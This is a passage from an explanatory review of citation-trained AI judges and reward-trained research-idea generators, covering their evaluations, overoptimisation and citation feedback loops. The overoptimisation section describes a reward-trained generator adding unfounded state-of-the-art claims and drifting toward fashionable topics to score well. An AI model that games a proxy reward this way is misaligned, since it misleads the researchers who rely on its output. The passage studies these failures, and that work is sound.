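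Li and Jacobson compared this with two other versions. In one, Haiku replaced MIRAI in choosing the recent papers and the final proposal. The other picked a recent paper at random and wrote a single proposal. In each of 300 trials, all three versions used the same older paper. GPT-5.4 compared the proposals in both orders, and the team counted a reversed verdict as a tie. MIRAI also scored the proposals.

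| Comparison | GPT-5.4's verdicts | MIRAI's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| MIRAI's selection v Haiku's selection | 22.0% v 62.0% | 96.3% v 3.7% |
| MIRAI's selection v unselected | 48.3% v 36.0% | 100% v 0% |
| Haiku's selection v unselected | 69.7% v 16.0% | 79.0% v 21.0% |

MIRAI was bound to prefer proposals it had already picked from 32 candidates. An outside judge preferred the alternative almost three times as often as MIRAI's picks, but a developer who looked only at MIRAI's scores would conclude that the pipeline worked almost perfectly.

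GPT-5.4 may be wrong too. It rated the proposals on novelty, technical soundness, significance and clarity, not on how many citations they would attract. Li and Jacobson also point out that GPT-5.4 and Haiku may share preferences common to language models, which would favour Haiku's selections. Only later citations could show which selections do better by MIRAI's own measure.

MIRAI's selections scored 0.82 points higher than the unselected proposals on significance and 0.24 higher on clarity, but no better on novelty or technical soundness. Haiku's selections beat MIRAI's by 1.17 points on soundness, the widest gap among the four ratings. MIRAI seems to select ideas that sound important without screening out technically weak ones. Li and Jacobson suggest combining the two selectors, which seems sensible because a language model could reject flawed proposals before MIRAI ranks the rest.

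### Rewarding ideas for the same goal

Kale and colleagues avoid one of Scientific Thinker's problems by training on descriptions that leave out results. They convert their reward model's five citation levels into rewards of 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 and 5. They first train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate the ideas in real papers, given only the papers' goals. The model then writes four ideas for each goal, and they use a version of GRPO to train the model to make higher-reward ideas more likely.

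The reward model learned from one set of about 50,000 papers and the generator from another. If both had used the same papers, the reward model might have given high scores to ideas it had memorized, and the generator could have learned to reproduce them. The split reduces this risk, but both models started from the same Qwen3 model and both sets come from the same collection of papers, so the models may still share biases.

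All four ideas in a group have the same goal, so the reward model can guide the generator only by telling those ideas apart. Kale and colleagues also tested simpler predictors that use only word counts, one of which was right 34.5% of the time when given only the goal and 36.2% of the time when also given the idea. They report no goal-only version of the full reward model, so it is unclear how much of its 48.0% accuracy helps in choosing between ideas for the same goal.

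For the evaluation, three GPT models were given a goal from a past paper, the paper's own idea and a generated one, and judged whether the generated idea was impactful relative to the published one. The table shows how often they judged that it was, over 7,472 goals.

| Evaluator | Original model | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
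| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| Majority vote | 30.7% | 26.6% | 51.7% |

All three evaluators rated the reward-trained model highest, by a wide margin. But their scores differ so much from one another that the 51.7% means little by itself, and it doesn't show that half the ideas are as good as published ones. Comparing each idea with a real one for the same goal is still a better design than comparing two generated ideas, because it gives the evaluator a fixed reference.

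Kale and colleagues also report a score that gives more credit when the published idea was highly cited, but the figures don't fit their definition. With five nearly equal groups weighted from 1 to 5, a success rate of 51.7% should give an average of at least 0.93, even if the successes were concentrated in the least cited groups. They report 0.763, so the unweighted rates are safer to use.

### Checking ideas against later papers

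An evaluator can give an idea generator only old literature and check whether its ideas resemble papers published later, which avoids asking a language model for its opinion. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) did this for ten AI topics, with a cutoff of June 2023. It tested two systems that used the same language model. One read earlier papers before proposing ideas, while the other received only the topic's name. Each produced 100 ideas, which Jiang compared with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months.

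An idea scores zero if no later paper is similar enough. Otherwise it gets the highest score among its matches, where a paper's score is:

h = 0.6 × c + 0.4 × v

Here *c* is the paper's citation count rescaled from 0 to 1, and *v* is 1 if the paper appeared at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. The system that read papers averaged 0.297, and the other 0.119. A language model judge rated the two almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. For the system that read papers, ideas the judge considered more novel or impactful tended to have lower HindSight scores, with correlations of −0.29 and −0.23. Jiang found that the judge often liked grand but vague proposals, such as "unified approaches", that matched nothing specific.

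This is a warning about rewarding ideas with a language model's opinion, but HindSight has weaknesses too. The median score of the system that read papers was 0.403. Probably 0.4 of that came from the conference and almost none from citations, so the score mostly measures whether an idea resembles a paper from a leading conference. The generator's training data also ran until December 2023, six months past the cutoff, so the model may have been trained on some of the papers it was supposed to anticipate, although Jiang calls the gap a safety margin. An original idea that nobody pursued scores zero, as a bad idea does.

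*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares whole collections of ideas. AI agents searched literature from before 2026 in four areas of computer science and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the team compared with human papers from January to August 2026. Because human papers rarely match each other closely, the team used the similarity among them as the standard. The agents reached about 26% of this human level in matching the literature that the papers cited, and 18% in matching their ideas. They matched the problems that researchers studied more often than the specific approaches they took. When the collections were made up to 17 times larger, the scores levelled off well below the human level.

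Most proposals that matched no human paper were probably weak rather than ahead of their time. To check this, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which were which, and the unmatched proposals got the worst ratings. Experts might still undervalue a few very unusual ideas, as reviewers sometimes do with papers.

Neither study tested a generator trained on citation rewards. Running Scientific Thinker and its original version through the IdeaTaste comparison would show whether the reward brings its ideas closer to what researchers pursue. The comparison would measure agreement with researchers' choices rather than impact, but it wouldn't depend on a panel of language models predicting citations.

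### Overoptimisation

Choosing ideas by an imperfect score usually improves their quality at first, though by less than it raises the score. Suppose the judge's scores correlate at 0.3 with true quality. The highest-scoring of 32 ideas will be about 2.1 standard deviations above average on the judge's score and about 0.6 above average in quality. With 1,000 ideas, those figures rise to 3.2 and 1.0.

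This stops being true if the search finds ideas whose scores don't track their quality as they usually do. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, define overoptimisation as the point where a higher proxy reward means a lower true reward. The main earlier experiment they describe, from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), used one fixed reward model in place of human judges. The researchers trained other reward models to imitate it, then optimised language models against the imitations. The true reward rose at first, then fell as the language models moved further from their starting points.

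Aouad and colleagues worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their simplified model:

gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)) )

Here σ is the spread in true quality, *K* measures how far the generator has moved from its original behaviour, *M* is the number of preference pairs, and *p* is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given request. Suppose *M* is 720,341, as in SciJudgeBench, and *p* is one in a thousand. When *K* is 2, the gain can be at most 2σ. The limit rises to 3.8σ when *K* reaches 7.3, and moving the generator further can't raise it. Ten times as many pairs would raise this maximum only to 4.4σ.

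A formula of this shape closely fitted the results of their experiments. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard and trained models of up to 4 billion parameters to imitate it. But the formula assumes that the labels come from the true standard, perhaps with random errors. Citation labels don't come from that standard, so training on more pairs wouldn't necessarily lead to better ideas.

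Nobody has shown overoptimisation in Scientific Thinker. Showing it would require a separate measure of quality at several stages of training, and Tong and colleagues report win rates only for the finished models. The proxy and another judge differ greatly on MIRAI's selections, but those selections still beat the unselected proposals. The likely problems below are therefore mostly inferences from how the judge was trained.

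One risk is that the generated ideas will favor fashionable topics, since popular topics attract citations and all the seed papers are recent and highly cited. The evaluators' comments about research trends are consistent with this, but a few examples can't show that the reward caused it. A developer could test for an effect by generating ideas from the same seed papers before and after training and counting how often each topic appears.

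The reward could also encourage inflated claims. In one example from Kale and colleagues, the reward-trained model's idea includes a claim of state-of-the-art results on two datasets for a system nobody has built, even though the training descriptions were meant to leave results out. The original model's idea for the same goal contains no such claim. To test for the problem, a developer could delete reported results from the generated ideas and see how many of the judge's verdicts change. Telling the generator to describe only a plan would make such claims less likely.

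Ideas may become less varied too, because Scientific Thinker gets no reward for proposing something different from its other seven ideas. If one type of idea usually wins, all eight will tend towards it. Language models' ideas already lack variety without reward training. Ideas about machine learning systems from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 17% on Zhong and colleagues' measure of diversity when the agents knew only the research area, compared with 85% for human papers. Assigning each agent a topic and showing it other agents' proposals raised this to 53%. Rating ideas one at a time can't detect this problem, so it is worth comparing the range of generated ideas with the range in published papers, as *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) does.

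Using several reward models can reduce overoptimisation, because an idea that exploits one model's quirks may not score highly on the others. But if all of them were trained on citations, they will probably all give higher scores to popular topics, so adding a judge trained on soundness or experimental results would help more.

### When recommendations become training data

If many people follow the recommendations of a judge such as MIRAI, the recommended papers will get more readers and probably more citations. The next judge will then learn from citation counts that those recommendations influenced.

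Suppose a judge would pick the more cited paper in 70% of pairs if nobody saw its predictions. A popular service then starts recommending the judge's picks, and the extra attention reverses the outcome in one-fifth of the pairs the judge would have got wrong. Its measured accuracy rises to 76%, although it is no better at judging research. A new judge trained on these pairs will learn the old judge's mistakes in the reversed pairs as correct answers.

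Nobody has measured this effect for a citation-trained judge. But the arXiv papers that reached the top of a daily list by accident later had far more citations, so a little extra visibility can have a lasting effect. A recommendation that stays in place for months might have a larger effect.

Idea generators could strengthen the loop. Scientific Thinker starts from highly cited papers, and anyone who carries out one of its ideas will probably cite the paper that inspired it. Zhong and colleagues note that work written by AI agents has begun to enter the scientific literature, so some of the citing papers may also come from systems trained to prefer the same topics. Kale and colleagues warn that people could use such systems to produce ideas for attention or citations rather than scientific value.

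A recommendation service could limit the damage by filling a small share of its list at random and recording which papers it showed. Comparing papers the judge recommended with similar papers shown at random would reveal how many extra citations come from its influence. Developers could then train the next judge on pairs in which both papers had the same chance of being seen. They should also keep a test set of papers from before the service began, since a judge that improves on new papers but not on old ones may only be predicting its own influence.
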